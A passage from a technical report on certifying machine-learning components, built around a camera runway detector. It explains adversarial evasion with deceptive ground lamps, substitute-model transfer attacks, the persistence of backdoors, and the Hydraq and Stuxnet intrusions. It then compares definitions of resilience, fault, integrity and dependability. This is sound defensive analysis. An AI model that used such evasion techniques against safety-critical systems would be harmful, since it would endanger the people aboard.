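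ATLAS changes quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies for the September 2025 version. A later count by EC-Council, a training organisation, gives 170 techniques and 57 case studies, though the 170 probably includes sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the ATLAS team now publishes a release every month and has expanded its coverage of language models and of agents, which are systems that act with little human oversight. A certification file that cites ATLAS has to name the release, or an assessor may open a different list from the one the applicant used.

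Since September 2025, ATLAS has also graded each technique by the evidence behind its use. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The grade records what people have already done, not the probability of an attack, so an opponent could still use a technique graded only "feasible". The case studies also need careful reading, because CyberDefenders calls them real attacks on real systems, while Vassilev and colleagues describe several that they take from ATLAS as demonstrations by researchers that led to no attacks in the wild.

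Security teams also rely on two public registers. The CVE list gives an identifier to each disclosed vulnerability in a particular product, and the CWE list describes types of weakness that can occur in many products. Both include some entries that concern trained models. In one attack that Vassilev and colleagues mention, researchers trained a copy of the model in Proofpoint's email filter and used the copy to get messages past the real filter. The vulnerability they exploited is listed as CVE-2019-20634. The CWE list includes CWE-1039, for recognition systems that do not adequately detect or handle adversarial changes to their input, and CWE-1427, for products that build a language model's prompt from outside input without neutralising that input.

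These entries concern products that contain a model and mishandle its inputs or outputs. It is less clear what a register should record about $\theta$ alone. A CVE record normally lists the affected versions so that users can move to an unaffected one. If the runway detector mistakes lamps for a runway, the retrained version may make the same mistake, and so may a competitor's detector, because adversarial examples transfer between models. Vassilev and colleagues refer freely to vulnerabilities in a model's weights, but they warn that users may be unable to find them by inspection, although they often can in open-source software.

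A certifier should treat a search of the vulnerability registers that finds nothing as very weak evidence that a learned component has no vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is defined as an internal fault that lets an external fault do harm, whether or not any register lists it, and the certification file should say so.

### The lamps from start to finish

We can now apply the whole analysis to the deceptive ground lights. The assets are the people on board, the aircraft, and the integrity of the two numbers the autopilot uses to steer. Suppose the threat actor is a man with a grievance against the airline who has a van and a few hundred pounds' worth of lamps. He has no access to the aircraft or its software, but he knows that the airline's aircraft use cameras to land, and he can train a substitute network on public pictures of runways.

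There are two vulnerabilities. The network tends to take two converging rows of lights for the edges of a runway, and the position program accepts the network's corners without checking them.

The attacker first tests lamp patterns on his substitute network, using simulated views from different heights, and then sets out the lamps in the field one evening at dusk. Physical attacks are harder than altering a file because the pattern has to work at changing distances and angles, in changing light and through a real camera. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that met such conditions, using stickers on road signs and printed spectacle frames. Setting out the lamps is, in NIST's terms, an evasion attack at the deployment stage. The attacker's goal is to violate integrity, his capability is control of the input, and his knowledge is close to black-box.

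The network returns the corners of a runway that does not exist, and the autopilot steers towards the field. The impact could be a crash, or only a scare if the crew take over in time.

Several controls might help. The airport can patrol the field, and the engineers can retrain the network with images of deceptive lamps. The position program can compare the detected runway's position with the real runway's known coordinates and alert the crew to abandon the approach if they disagree. The attacker will adapt to some of these controls. For example, if the retrained network rejects rows with the wrong spacing, he can measure the real spacing and copy it. The coordinate check would be much harder to defeat because rearranging the lamps doesn't change where the real runway is, although someone with better equipment could also interfere with the aircraft's satellite navigation.

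To estimate the risk, the engineers have to judge how likely anyone is to try the attack, with little or no history of such attacks to consult, and how often an attempt would succeed with the controls in place. Measuring the effort an attack requires is one way to make the estimate less speculative.

One could also argue that this attack lies outside NIST's taxonomy if the lamps would deceive a tired pilot or a conventional edge-finding program just as well, because the attack would then not depend on the statistical nature of machine learning. Traditional cybersecurity taxonomies may not cover it either, since nobody touched a computer. A certification vocabulary can avoid this problem by defining an attack by the attacker's intent and the effect on the service, whatever technology the detector uses.

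### Dacier's two attacks

MAFTIA's definition of an intrusion does not fit the lamps well either, because they are hardware in a field and nobody gets into the system's software. In 2011, Dacier raised a similar question about the dependability framework, asking whether its concepts still applied to Hydraq and Stuxnet, two attacks that had made many security specialists rethink their assumptions.

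The Hydraq attack lasted from about mid-2009 until December and targeted at least 30 companies. A few carefully chosen employees visited a malicious web page, which used an unpatched flaw in Internet Explorer to install a remote-control program. The attackers could then watch an employee's screen live, wait until the employee left the desk, and use the credentials stored on the machine to act as that person.

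Stuxnet, which came to light in July 2010, was far more sophisticated. It was likely meant to destroy one industrial plant, probably in Iran. The machines that programmed the plant's controllers were on an isolated network, so Stuxnet travelled on removable drives such as USB keys and then spread through four unpatched Microsoft vulnerabilities. It took over Step7, the software engineers use to program the controllers, which let it change the controllers' instructions and show the operators false readings.

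Once inside, neither group needed a further attack. Stuxnet used Step7 for its intended purpose, reprogramming controllers, and the Hydraq attackers used privileges that a legitimate user held. Someone had plainly intruded, but a narrow technical analysis of these later steps would find no attack or vulnerability.

Dacier resolves this by treating intrusion detection as a form of error detection. Most commercial products look for signs of known attacks, so they report attempts, such as a stranger probing a machine to see which services it offers. An older approach compares the system's current behaviour with what is normal and may detect that something is wrong without identifying the cause. The dependability framework also calls for correcting the error after detection, then finding and isolating the fault. Dacier found that security researchers had put little effort into either step. He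 concludes that the dependability concepts "prove to be resilient" to the new threats, are adequate for reasoning about them, and help show where research is needed.

Dacier's test of the framework was fairly undemanding. He applied it to two cases after the event, in a book honouring one of the framework's authors, and a framework this general can describe almost anything. Still, the neglect of recovery is a real finding, which he reached by comparing security practice with the dependability terms.

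The description extends fairly easily to learned components. The runway detector is built to receive light through its lens, so a monitor designed to detect break-ins will miss the lamps, as it would have missed Stuxnet running inside Step7. The false corners put the aircraft's steering into an erroneous state, which a check against the runway's coordinates can detect whether lamps, fog or a bad label caused it.

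The remedies carry over less well. Detection by comparison with normal behaviour works only if abnormal inputs look different from normal ones, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that adversarial examples may come from the same distribution as the training data. They also cite a proof that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them correctly, which is an unsolved problem. A monitor that uses only the camera image therefore has the same difficulty as the network it monitors. The coordinates help because they come from a source other than the image.

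Finding and isolating the fault is harder still. Engineers can search a controller for foreign instructions and reload a clean copy, but the detector's tendency to classify rows of lamps as runways is spread through $\theta$, and every copy has it. Retraining may reduce the tendency without removing it, and may have no effect on a planted backdoor. Backdoors in some generative models have survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training. An operator can, however, isolate the whole component immediately by switching off the detector and handing the landing to the crew.

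## Stating which meaning of resilience is used

When an operator switches off the detector and hands the landing to the crew, the detector's service stops but the landing goes on. This is a success under some definitions of resilience and a failure under others. The definitions differ on what a system has to survive and whether it may stop working temporarily, and some include the people around the equipment in the system. The choice of definition matters most for the repainted runway, because a change is the only thing the system has to survive in that case.

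### Laprie: dependability that persists through change

In a lecture of September 2007, Laprie defined resilience as the persistence of dependability "when facing evolutionary changes". A month later, ReSIST's *Resilience for Survivability in IST*, a set of workshop slides, dropped the word "evolutionary", as does the wording that Dacier quotes from Laprie: "The persistence of service delivery that can justifiably be trusted, when facing changes." *From Dependability to Resilience* (Laprie, 2008) presented the idea at the international conference on dependable systems. An applicant should use the wording without "evolutionary", since someone could argue that a cosmetic change is not evolutionary and so is not covered by the earlier definition.

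A resilient system in this sense can still fail. As ReSIST points out, dependability only requires a system to avoid failures that are unacceptably frequent or severe, so resilience requires the system to stay within those limits while things change. The changes themselves may cause failures, for example when new equipment is incompatible with the old.

Laprie sorts changes from three viewpoints. The examples in this table are for the runway detector.

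| Viewpoint | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | Functional | The airline wants the detector to find helipads too |
| | Environmental | An airport repaints its runway |
| | Technological | A new model of camera replaces the old one |
| Prospect | Foreseen | The airport has announced the date of the repainting |
| | Foreseeable | Airports repaint runways from time to time, but nobody knows which will be next |
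| | Unforeseen | An airport adopts a kind of marking that nobody had thought of |
| Timing | Short term (seconds to hours) | The light fades during an approach |
| | Medium term (hours to months) | Engineers load a retrained $\theta$ |
| | Long term (months to years) | The airline merges with one that flies to other airports |

Every change gets one class from each viewpoint, which makes 27 combinations. The classes do not specify who must foresee a change for it to be classed as foreseen. If an airport announces the repainting and nobody at the airline reads the announcement, the airport foresaw the change and the airline did not. A certification file should therefore name the person or organisation whose foresight counts.

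Laprie defines two attributes similar to resilience: robustness, the persistence of dependability with respect to external faults, and survivability, its persistence in the presence of active faults. The lamps in the field test the detector's robustness, and the repainted runway tests resilience. If the network has learned to mark taxiways, a taxiway activates that fault and tests the aircraft's survivability.

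In his later slides, Laprie blurs these boundaries by counting interaction faults as environmental changes, development and physical faults as technological changes, and specification faults as functional changes. An attack is an interaction fault, so under this classification it would test both robustness and resilience. An applicant who wants to keep the attributes separate has to state that "change" excludes faults. Otherwise, resilience covers nearly everything.

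Laprie also names four technologies for resilience, which support the familiar means of fault prevention, tolerance, removal and forecasting. Evolvability is the capacity to adapt to change. Assessability covers the verification and evaluation that justify trust. Diversity helps complex systems avoid single points of failure, and usability concerns the people and other systems that use the service.

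Assessability probably matters most to a certifier. Laprie argues that engineers need to keep verifying a system in operation, because some of its configurations do not exist before deployment. He describes a planned project that would copy a running system from snapshots and disturb the copies without altering the system itself. A supplier could do something similar for the runway detector by running each day's images through a copy of the network on the ground and watching for a rise in wrong corners. This might reveal within days that a runway had been repainted.

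### NIST: carrying on with an attacker inside

In *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (NIST SP 800-160, volume 2), Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues (2021) define "cyber resiliency" as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to trouble. The definition covers systems that use or depend on computing resources, and the trouble may be an attack, a power failure or an unusually heavy load. They assume that a skilled, well-funded and persistent adversary, who may enter through a supplier, will breach the defences and stay for a long time.

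The four verbs are the goals:

- Anticipating means staying prepared, with contingency plans and information about threats.
- Withstanding means continuing the essential functions despite the trouble, even if nobody has detected it or people have mistaken it for user error.
- Recovering means restoring functions during and after the trouble. It is hard to know how far to trust what has been restored, and an intruder may use the confusion to get back in.
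- Adapting means modifying functions, or whatever supports them, in response to *predicted* changes in technology, operations or threats.

The objectives are below the goals and are specific enough for engineers to assess. They include preparing realistic courses of action, limiting damage and restoring as much function as possible. The next level down consists of techniques, such as redundancy, diversity, deception and non-persistence, which means keeping a resource only as long as it is needed. Many techniques do not depend on detecting the attacker. For example, technicians could load a fresh, verified copy of $\theta$ before every flight, so that tampering in the aircraft would last one flight at most, even if unnoticed. This would not remove a backdoor planted during training, since every copy would contain it.

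Although the analysis begins with an attacker, Ross and colleagues intend all the goals, objectives and techniques except deception and unpredictability to apply to fires and floods as well. They add that engineers could apply them to a system with no computers, such as a water-powered sawmill. Engineers could therefore also apply them to a repainted runway.

Ross and colleagues' meaning still differs from Laprie's in two ways that affect a certificate. Laprie's changes include unforeseen ones, while their goal of adapting covers only predicted changes. They also allow a system to run in a degraded state as long as the organisation's essential functions continue. They apply the idea at every level from a single component to a whole nation, so an applicant has to choose the level.

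### Resilience engineering: what people and organisations do

Resilience engineering is a movement among safety specialists who study industrial plants, railways, hospitals and other systems that combine people and machines. According to *Fault tolerance and resilience* (Strigini, 2012), they think established safety practice puts too much effort into listing every route to an accident and planning a defence against each. They want more attention to people's ability to respond when something unplanned happens.

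David Woods, one of the movement's founders, separates four ideas that people call resilience. *Rebound* is returning to normal after a disruption. *Robustness* is absorbing the kinds of disturbance one has prepared for. *Graceful extensibility* is stretching to deal with a surprise at the edge of one's preparations, where a brittle system would collapse. *Sustained adaptability* is staying able to adapt over a long period and through many surprises. Another founder, Erik Hollnagel, lists four abilities: responding to events, monitoring what could soon become a problem, learning from experience, and anticipating developments further ahead.

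The airline, the supplier and the airport can learn from a bad landing or anticipate a repainting, but a network with frozen parameters can't. Evidence of these abilities therefore has to come from the organisations' procedures and records, and a certifier who examines only the detector's design will not find it. The same is true to a lesser degree of any computer system, because people design, maintain and use it. Strigini gives the example of air traffic control, where people and automation back each other up, so studying the equipment alone reveals only a small part of the system's dependability.

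Some writers in the movement use "resilience" for the behaviour of an organisation that recovers from trouble, and others use it for the characteristics that they believe produce this behaviour, such as experience, intuition and improvisation. Strigini quotes one author who calls each of these traits a "double-edged sword". For example, a crew that is good at improvising may land safely without the detector, but may also get used to working around its warnings. A certifier should ask for evidence of the behaviour, because the characteristics could help or harm.

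The movement also treats resilience as only one means of achieving safety. Strigini notes that some organisations achieve safety through rigid, hierarchical procedures planned in advance. An airline that forbids its crews to improvise may score badly for resilience in this sense and still be very safe.

### What researchers on learned components mean by it

Research on learned components often uses "resilience" more narrowly. *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence* (Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues, 2023) cites one study that used the word to mean robustness to adversarial attacks and another that used it to mean robustness to injected faults. Some proposals measured how much disturbance a system absorbs but not how fast it recovers. A study of adaptation to changing data compared only the speed of recovery.

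Moskalenko and colleagues propose a broader meaning that covers faults, adversarial attacks and drift, their term for distribution shift. They describe the response in four phases taken from a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences report on natural disasters: planning, absorbing the disturbance, recovering and adapting.

Some of the methods in their survey would suit the runway detector. A component cannot always absorb a disturbance completely, but it can degrade gracefully by giving a coarser answer when it is unsure of the precise one. The detector might report a runway ahead without giving the positions of its corners. This would not be enough to steer by, but it would warn the crew.

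Moskalenko and colleagues also report a formula from earlier work for choosing a design $g$ from the possible designs $G$:

$$g^* = \arg\max_{g\in G}\big\{\eta\,J(g) + (1-\eta)\,R(g)\big\}$$

$J$ measures performance in normal conditions, $R$ measures resilience under disturbance, and $\eta$ sets the weight of each. A developer who uses this formula can gain resilience by giving up some accuracy in normal conditions. A certifier would therefore want a separate minimum for $J$. Otherwise, an applicant could improve the detector's score for repainted runways while making it worse at detecting ordinary ones.

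Moskalenko and colleagues conclude that developers can potentially make an AI system resilient through its architecture and training. They base this on a review of methods that mostly deal with one kind of disturbance or one phase. They also observe that studies very rarely measure more than one property of resilience at once, so it is unclear from the review whether a single system can have all these properties together.

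Adapting makes certification especially difficult. A network that keeps learning in service is no longer the one the certifier examined. It may also lose old skills as it gains new ones (catastrophic forgetting), so a network that has just learned the new markings might do worse at airports with the old ones. An attacker can also feed it false data that imitates a real change, and Moskalenko and colleagues report that existing drift detectors cannot tell the difference. Strigini warns more generally that flexible defences may behave in unforeseen and harmful ways because they are complex.

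The runway detector avoids some of this because its parameters are frozen in flight and engineers adapt it on the ground. But forgetting is still possible, which is one more reason to rerun the old tests on every new $\theta$.

### Is it only a new name for fault tolerance?

Strigini asks whether "resilience" might just be a fashionable word for what engineers already study as fault tolerance, dependability or security. Laprie, who called the word a buzzword, had some sympathy with this idea. For example, *Ontology and taxonomies of resilience* (Vlacheas, Stavroulaki and colleagues, 2011), written for the EU's network security agency, builds resilience requirements for networks from requirements for reliability, maintainability and availability, which are all already attributes of dependability. It adds that engineers should consider the three in combination.

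According to Strigini, a specialised word is justified when a concept needs its own name and lacks one. "Dependability" met this test because engineers had given "reliability" a narrower meaning and needed another word for the everyday one.

The best argument for the term "resilience" is that tolerating change is a distinct problem. Strigini reports that existing methods work reasonably well for systems that are fairly closed and unchanging, but less well for systems that are open, interconnected and able to change without their designers' involvement. A new component can trigger an old bug in another component, and a new connection can expose the system to new attackers. *How Resilient is your computer system?* states the difference most clearly, describing a system as resilient when changes do not invalidate its dependability mechanisms.

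For example, suppose the position program rejects any runway whose width does not match the airport chart. The airport then repaints the edge lines closer together, but the aircraft still carries last month's chart. The network finds the new lines correctly, and the program rejects the result. The width check, which the engineers added to tolerate the network's faults, works as designed. However, it assumes that the chart matches the runway, which is no longer true after the repainting.

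The older dependability taxonomy can also describe the whole episode, since the outdated chart is itself a fault, and Laprie's own slides include faults among the changes. But the taxonomy is easiest to apply after the event, when someone knows which fault to look for. Before the event, a list of faults may not prompt anyone to ask which assumptions about the world each safeguard depends on, and who will notice when they stop being true. The word "resilience" is worth keeping if it makes an applicant answer those questions. If the applicant means only that the system tolerates faults, "fault tolerance" is clearer.

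### One repainted runway, several verdicts

Suppose an airport repaints its runway overnight with markings that are not in any of the training images. On the first approach the next morning, the network returns the wrong corners. The position program compares them with the runway's known coordinates, finds a mismatch and alerts the crew, who land by hand. The airline then stops using the detector at that airport. The supplier photographs the new markings, retrains the network and repeats the tests, and the detector is back in use six weeks later. The specification allows it to be out of use at any one airport for two days a year. The airport had announced the repainting, but nobody at the airline was responsible for reading such announcements.

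| Meaning of resilience | What counts as success | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness alone, as in some research on learned components | The output stays correct | Not resilient: the corners were wrong |
| Fault tolerance | The system catches errors before they cause a failure | Resilient, if the system is the aircraft with its crew |
| Laprie | Dependability stays within its limits through the change | Not resilient: the detector was out of use for six weeks, not two days |
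| Ross and colleagues | Essential functions continue, and people prepare, restore and adapt | Mostly resilient: the landing continued and the detector came back, but nobody had prepared |
| Woods's rebound | The system returns to normal | Resilient |
| Hollnagel's abilities | The organisation responds, monitors, learns and anticipates | Partly resilient: the airline did not anticipate |
| Moskalenko and colleagues | The AI system absorbs the disturbance, recovers and adapts | Weak: the network absorbed nothing, and engineers did the rest |

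All the verdicts concern the same detector over the same six weeks, so an applicant could call it resilient, an assessor could disagree, and both would be telling the truth.

Under Laprie's definition, the answer still depends on the two-day limit and on treating the detector as the system. If the system is the whole landing, including the crew, its service stayed correct throughout, and the same definition gives the opposite answer.

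If the network had happened to read the new markings correctly, it would count as robust, and as resilient in Laprie's sense. But the same weakness would remain under Hollnagel's test, because the airline might never learn that the runway had changed. The network could still misread the markings used in the next repainting.

A usable claim therefore has to state the system, the change and the limits along with the meaning. For the detector, the applicant might write: "Resilience is used in Laprie's sense. When an airport within the ODD repaints its runway, with or without notice, the camera system alerts the crew whenever it gives the autopilot a wrong position, and returns to use at that airport within two days." The detector would miss the two-day limit, so the applicant would have to speed up the retraining or ask the authority to accept a longer limit. The EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 22989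 also use the word, so the file should mark any passage that uses one of their meanings instead.

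## Finding the words that clash

Most engineers already know that "resilience" is vague, so an applicant can deal with it by stating which meaning they intend. Conflicts over words such as "fault" and "integrity" are more likely to go unnoticed, because every reader has a firm idea of what they mean. Two engineers can discuss the integrity of the runway detector without noticing that they mean different things by it. Finding these words therefore requires a method that doesn't depend on anyone sensing a problem.

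### Three questions for each definition

The engineer first lists the documents that the certification file relies on and copies out each one's definition of every important word, with the edition and clause. If a document uses a word without defining it, the next best evidence is a sentence that uses it. ResiliNets, a research initiative on resilient networks, keeps a list of this kind. Its editors give definitions from the literature for each term and mark the one they have chosen, though they warn that their choices may change.

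General vocabularies supply many definitions but rarely settle which to use. The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, *Systems and software engineering* (2017), has more than 500 pages of terms. Its introduction gives two aims that conflict, collecting the terms in use and standardising them. Many terms have several numbered definitions. Their order may reflect preference or a progression from general to specific uses, so a reader can't assume that the first is the recommended one. For these terms, the standard refers users to the source standards. The printed edition is a snapshot of an online database, so the file has to cite the edition or the date.

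The second step is to reduce each definition to three answers:

- What does the word apply to? It may be a person's action, a file, a component, a whole system or an organisation.
- Which causes does it cover? They may be accidents, attacks or changes, and they may arise inside or outside the system.
- What counts as a violation? For a word such as "fault", which names a trouble and not a property, the engineer asks instead what has to be true before the word applies.

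The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary defines "error tolerance" as the ability of a system or component to continue normal operation despite erroneous inputs. Error tolerance resembles Laprie's robustness but covers only inputs, while robustness covers every external fault, including radiation that upsets a chip. Robustness also allows failures as long as they are not unacceptably frequent or severe, whereas a single interruption of normal operation violates error tolerance. It is harder to decide whether error tolerance covers the lamps in the field, because the camera records their light accurately and someone could argue that the input is not erroneous.

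The third step is to compare the answers and sort the mismatches into four kinds, because each needs a different remedy:

- **One word for two concepts.** "Interference" meant weather to one team and intruders to the other. The file needs two words, or one word with a qualifier.
- **Two words for one concept.** Moskalenko and colleagues write "drift" where others write "distribution shift". The file should keep one and list the other as a synonym. Otherwise, an assessor may look for two sets of evidence, or an applicant may count one test twice.
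- **Partial overlap.** The definitions agree on most cases and disagree on a few, as with error tolerance and robustness. The engineer has to list the disputed cases and decide each one.
- **A concept missing from one side.** The dependability chain has no counterpart to the security engineer's "asset". The remedy is to import the word.

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) gives another example of a missing concept. It describes a road-vehicle standard based on the idea that a hazard can arise without any system failure, when the system meets a scenario it was not built to handle. An engineer who records only malfunctions has no category for such a hazard.

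Partial overlap is probably the hardest mismatch to notice, because both definitions give the same result in all the usual cases. Testing each pair of definitions on the same unusual cases helps reveal it, and the five ways of misleading the runway detector are enough for this.

### Error and fault

In the 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues, a fault causes an error, which may cause a failure. The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary has five definitions of "fault" and three of "error". The first definition of "fault" is the manifestation of an error in software, which reverses the taxonomy's order. The last is a defect that could result in an error if something activates it, which follows the taxonomy's order. The three definitions of "error" are a human action that produces an incorrect result, a difference between a computed value and the correct one, and an erroneous state of the system.

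The reversal is less of a contradiction than it seems. If "error" means a human action, a programmer's error leaves a fault in the program, and the 2004 taxonomy describes the same event as a mistake that leaves a fault. Combining definitions from different sources, however, can create a real contradiction. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* warns that these terms lack consistent meanings across standards, then defines errors as either erroneous states or human actions, and faults as manifestations of errors. If the error is a state, the wrong values inside the runway network would have to come before the fault in $\theta$ that produced them.

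Even within the vocabulary, some entries treat "error" and "fault" as interchangeable. "Error seeding", "bug seeding" and "fault seeding" are synonyms for deliberately adding known faults to a program to see how many the testers find. "Error prediction" is defined as an estimate of the number or nature of faults.

Other sources divide the chain differently. A University of Washington teaching slide, *Other definitions*, uses "error" for the human mistake, "defect" for the resulting code and "fault" for an incorrect internal state. Machine-learning researchers usually use "error" to mean a wrong output. For example, *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) sorts wrong predictions into generalisation, distributional and adversarial errors. The table applies four vocabularies to the example of the annotator who outlined a taxiway by mistake. A dash means that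 the definitions used here have no separate word for that stage.

| Vocabulary | The annotator outlines the taxiway | $\theta$ contains a tendency to mark taxiways | The network's intermediate values go wrong | The network returns the taxiway's corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avižienis and colleagues | Mistake | Fault | Error | Failure |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE, first definitions | Error | Fault | – | Failure |
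| University of Washington | Error | Defect | Fault | Failure |
| Mohseni and colleagues | Noisy label | – | – | Error |

"Error" appears in three of the four columns. A report that "the team found and corrected twelve errors" could mean that the team relabelled twelve images, that it recovered from twelve wrong internal states, or that the network gave twelve wrong answers.

Two shorter entries keep the fault, error and failure chain in the right order but still differ from the 2004 taxonomy. Electropedia's *software failure* (2015), from the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, is defined as the manifestation of a *dormant* software fault. In the 2004 taxonomy, a fault that produces an error is active, so a dormant one can't manifest itself. FAME's *Fault* (2025), part of a taxonomy for automated driving, notes that an error state in a subsystem could result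 in a fault for the system. This fits the 2004 taxonomy fairly well, but it leaves out the subsystem's failure, which comes between the subsystem's error and the system's fault.

An applicant who wants to cite an international standard could reasonably use the definitions of "error" and "fault" from ISO/IEC 15026-1, which the ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary lists as its third definition of "error" and its fifth of "fault". Together they follow the 2004 order, from fault to error. However, ISO/IEC 15026-1 defines a fault as a defect in the system or in a representation of it, which excludes the lamps, an external fault in the 2004 taxonomy. The file would need to add external faults explicitly.

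### Integrity

After the man with the lamps has sent an aircraft towards his field, an engineer can compare the parameters $\theta$ on board with the tested copy and find them identical. Nobody has altered the system, so its integrity has held in both the dependability and security senses. But NIST's taxonomy of attacks classes this kind of attack, evasion, as a violation of integrity.

The disagreement over integrity comes from different answers to the three questions. In the older senses, integrity applies to the system or its stored information, and altering either violates it, whereas in NIST's sense it applies to the output, and an attacker violates it by making the system give a wrong answer.

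In the poisoned-label case, an attacker altered the training images without permission, so the training set lost its integrity. But the parameters $\theta$ on board are still exactly the ones the engineers tested, so an applicant could truthfully claim that "the integrity of the parameters" was intact from the end of training to the crash. Functional-safety engineers also use the term "safety integrity", which their own standards define.

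The simplest remedy is to stop using the word on its own. Engineers can check the claim "Nobody has altered the stored parameters since the test" by comparing files. The claim "An attacker outside the aircraft cannot cause a wrong position to reach the autopilot" needs different evidence.

### Dependability and its rivals

In the 2004 taxonomy, dependability is a property of any system that delivers a service, and safety is one of its attributes. Mohseni and colleagues nearly turn this inside out. They treat safety as a concept for whole systems and dependability as one for units such as a single model, whose dependability the safety of the system requires. They define the dependability of a model as its ability to minimise prediction risk on a given test set. In the notation of the runway detector, the quantity to keep small is

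$$\hat R(h_\theta)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big[h_\theta(x_i)\neq u_i\big]$$

where $m$ is the number of test images and the bracket counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For corners, the engineers would have to decide how many pixels off makes an answer wrong.

Suppose the network is wrong on 10 of 10,000 test images, so that $\hat R = 0.001$. A network with this error rate may not be dependable over a whole landing. If the camera takes five images a second during the last minute of an approach, the network processes 300 images. If its wrong answers were independent, the chance of at least one would be $1-0.999^{300}$, or about 26%. In practice, wrong answers tend to come in runs because successive images look alike, so fewer landings would have any wrong answers, but those that did would have more. Runs are worse for the autopilot, which can probably ignore a single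 wrong answer.

The test figure also omits late answers, a broken camera and the amount of harm done. It doesn't account for the coordinate check either, which could make the whole system dependable despite a mediocre network. Mohseni and colleagues say openly that they consider only the unit. The risk is that somebody copies "the detector is dependable" from a test report into a safety file, where readers will take it as a claim about the landing.

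Dependability also competes with other terms. The 2004 paper compares it with survivability, trustworthiness and high confidence, and describes all four as essentially equivalent in their goals. *A visit to the jungle of terminology* (2017), a short workshop study by Avižienis, compares it with nine concepts: reliability, robustness, survivability, trustworthiness, high confidence, high assurance, fault management, self-healing and resilience. The study uses the 2004 taxonomy's account of dependability as the standard of comparison, and also considers how the Association for Computing Machinery's 2012 classification of computing topics represents the nine concepts.

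These nine terms do not all name the same concept. Reliability is already an attribute of dependability. Laprie (2008), in *De la sûreté de fonctionnement à la résilience*, a set of slides in French, treats robustness, survivability and resilience as secondary attributes that specialise the primary ones. Fault management and self-healing sound like ways of achieving dependability, so they belong with fault tolerance. The remaining three, trustworthiness, high confidence and high assurance, are alternative names for dependability itself. If three suppliers offer a "trustworthy" camera, a "high-confidence" network and a "high-assurance" position program, the certifier should suspect that the three terms name one concept and put the three questions to each supplier.

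Avižienis compared the other concepts with dependability, which he had helped to define. A security engineer might well start from trustworthiness instead, and the comparison would still be useful as long as everyone used the same starting point.

### Reliability

*From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) starts from the usual engineering definition of reliability, that a system or component performs its required functions under stated conditions for a specified period of time. It then reinterprets this definition for successive kinds of AI. For a conventional model, the function is accurate and consistent prediction. For a generative model, it includes producing factual and safe content. For an agent, it extends to reasoning, planning and pursuing goals safely, so a misaligned goal counts as a reliability failure.

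Part of this extension is harmless. The usual definition refers to required functions, so an agent that is required to plan and plans badly is already unreliable. But the unified definition that Lin and Zhang draw from these cases replaces "stated conditions" with "evolving conditions" and requires the system to perform its functions "safely" as well as accurately.

Both changes matter to a certifier. Testers can reproduce stated conditions, such as those in the operational design domain, but not conditions that are still evolving. And once reliability includes safety, engineers can no longer call a system reliable but unsafe, even when it is a detector that accurately returns the corners of an occupied runway at every attempt. Lin and Zhang themselves warn of a similar danger, that organisations which judge AI by the plausibility of its output may neglect traditional concerns about dependability.

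### Robustness and resilience

Tambon and colleagues reviewed 217 papers, most of them published between 2015 and 2020, on certifying systems that contain machine learning. They describe robustness as the ability to remain effective outside usual operating conditions. For certification, they write, it "characterizes the resilience of the model", and robust models have to be resilient to unknown inputs. In the research on learned components, however, Moskalenko and colleagues found a study that uses resilience to mean robustness to adversarial attacks. Taken together, these definitions are circular, and an engineer cannot tell from them what to test.

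Laprie avoids the circularity by using "event-based attributes", which tie robustness to external faults and resilience to changes. For Tambon and colleagues, robustness covers adversarial attacks, random noise and shifts in the data over time, so it includes some of what Laprie calls resilience.

The same review, by Tambon and colleagues, excludes security because security threats affect all systems, not just those with machine learning. It nevertheless discusses adversarial attacks at length under robustness, so a security engineer who stopped at the exclusion would miss much of the relevant material. The lamps would still fall outside its formal definition of an adversarial example, which requires the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original to a human, because a pilot could see them.

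### Safety and security in English, Chinese and French

English has separate words for safety and security. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* defines safety as preventing a system from harming its environment, and security as preventing the environment from harming the system. This distinction works best when applied to the single steps of an event. The lamps harm the system, which then endangers the passengers, so the event as a whole involves both security and safety.

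Research on AI has blurred the distinction. Mohseni and colleagues observe that machine-learning papers often use "safety" for a model's resistance to adversaries. Others use it for alignment, meaning that a system's goals and behaviour match human values. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* objects that alignment is a kind of system requirement, whereas safety engineers also ask what harm a system might do while meeting its requirements. By that reasoning, a detector that does exactly what the airline wants still needs a safety assessment.

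Chinese engineers write *anquan* (安全) for both safety and security. In *此安全非彼安全* (*Not All anquan Is the Same*), Zhao (2026) shows that "safety-security co-assurance" therefore becomes "*anquan*-*anquan* co-assurance", and "security-informed safety" becomes "*anquan*-informed *anquan*". Functional safety and information security each have a settled Chinese name, but the general concepts of safety and security do not have separate ones.

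Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* (安保), a word from diplomacy and public protection, for security. He rejects *anfang* (安防) because it suggests burglar alarms and video surveillance. He thinks the strongest objection to his proposal is that laws, standards and textbooks already use *anquan* for both, so he would leave official names unchanged and introduce *anbao* in new papers and project documents. It is unclear whether engineers will adopt *anbao*, but even if they don't, translators can already follow his advice to print the English word in brackets at first use.

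French has the opposite difficulty, with several terms that sound alike. Laprie translates dependability as *sûreté de fonctionnement*, which includes *sécurité-innocuité* for safety (roughly "security as harmlessness") and *sécurité-immunité* for security. The suffixes are precise but easy to drop. Laprie's own list of primary attributes has plain *sécurité*, and readers must infer from the neighbouring words that he means safety. French civil aviation uses *sûreté* for protection against unlawful acts, so an aviation inspector could mistake *sûreté de fonctionnement* for a security term.

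### Six words applied to the runway detector

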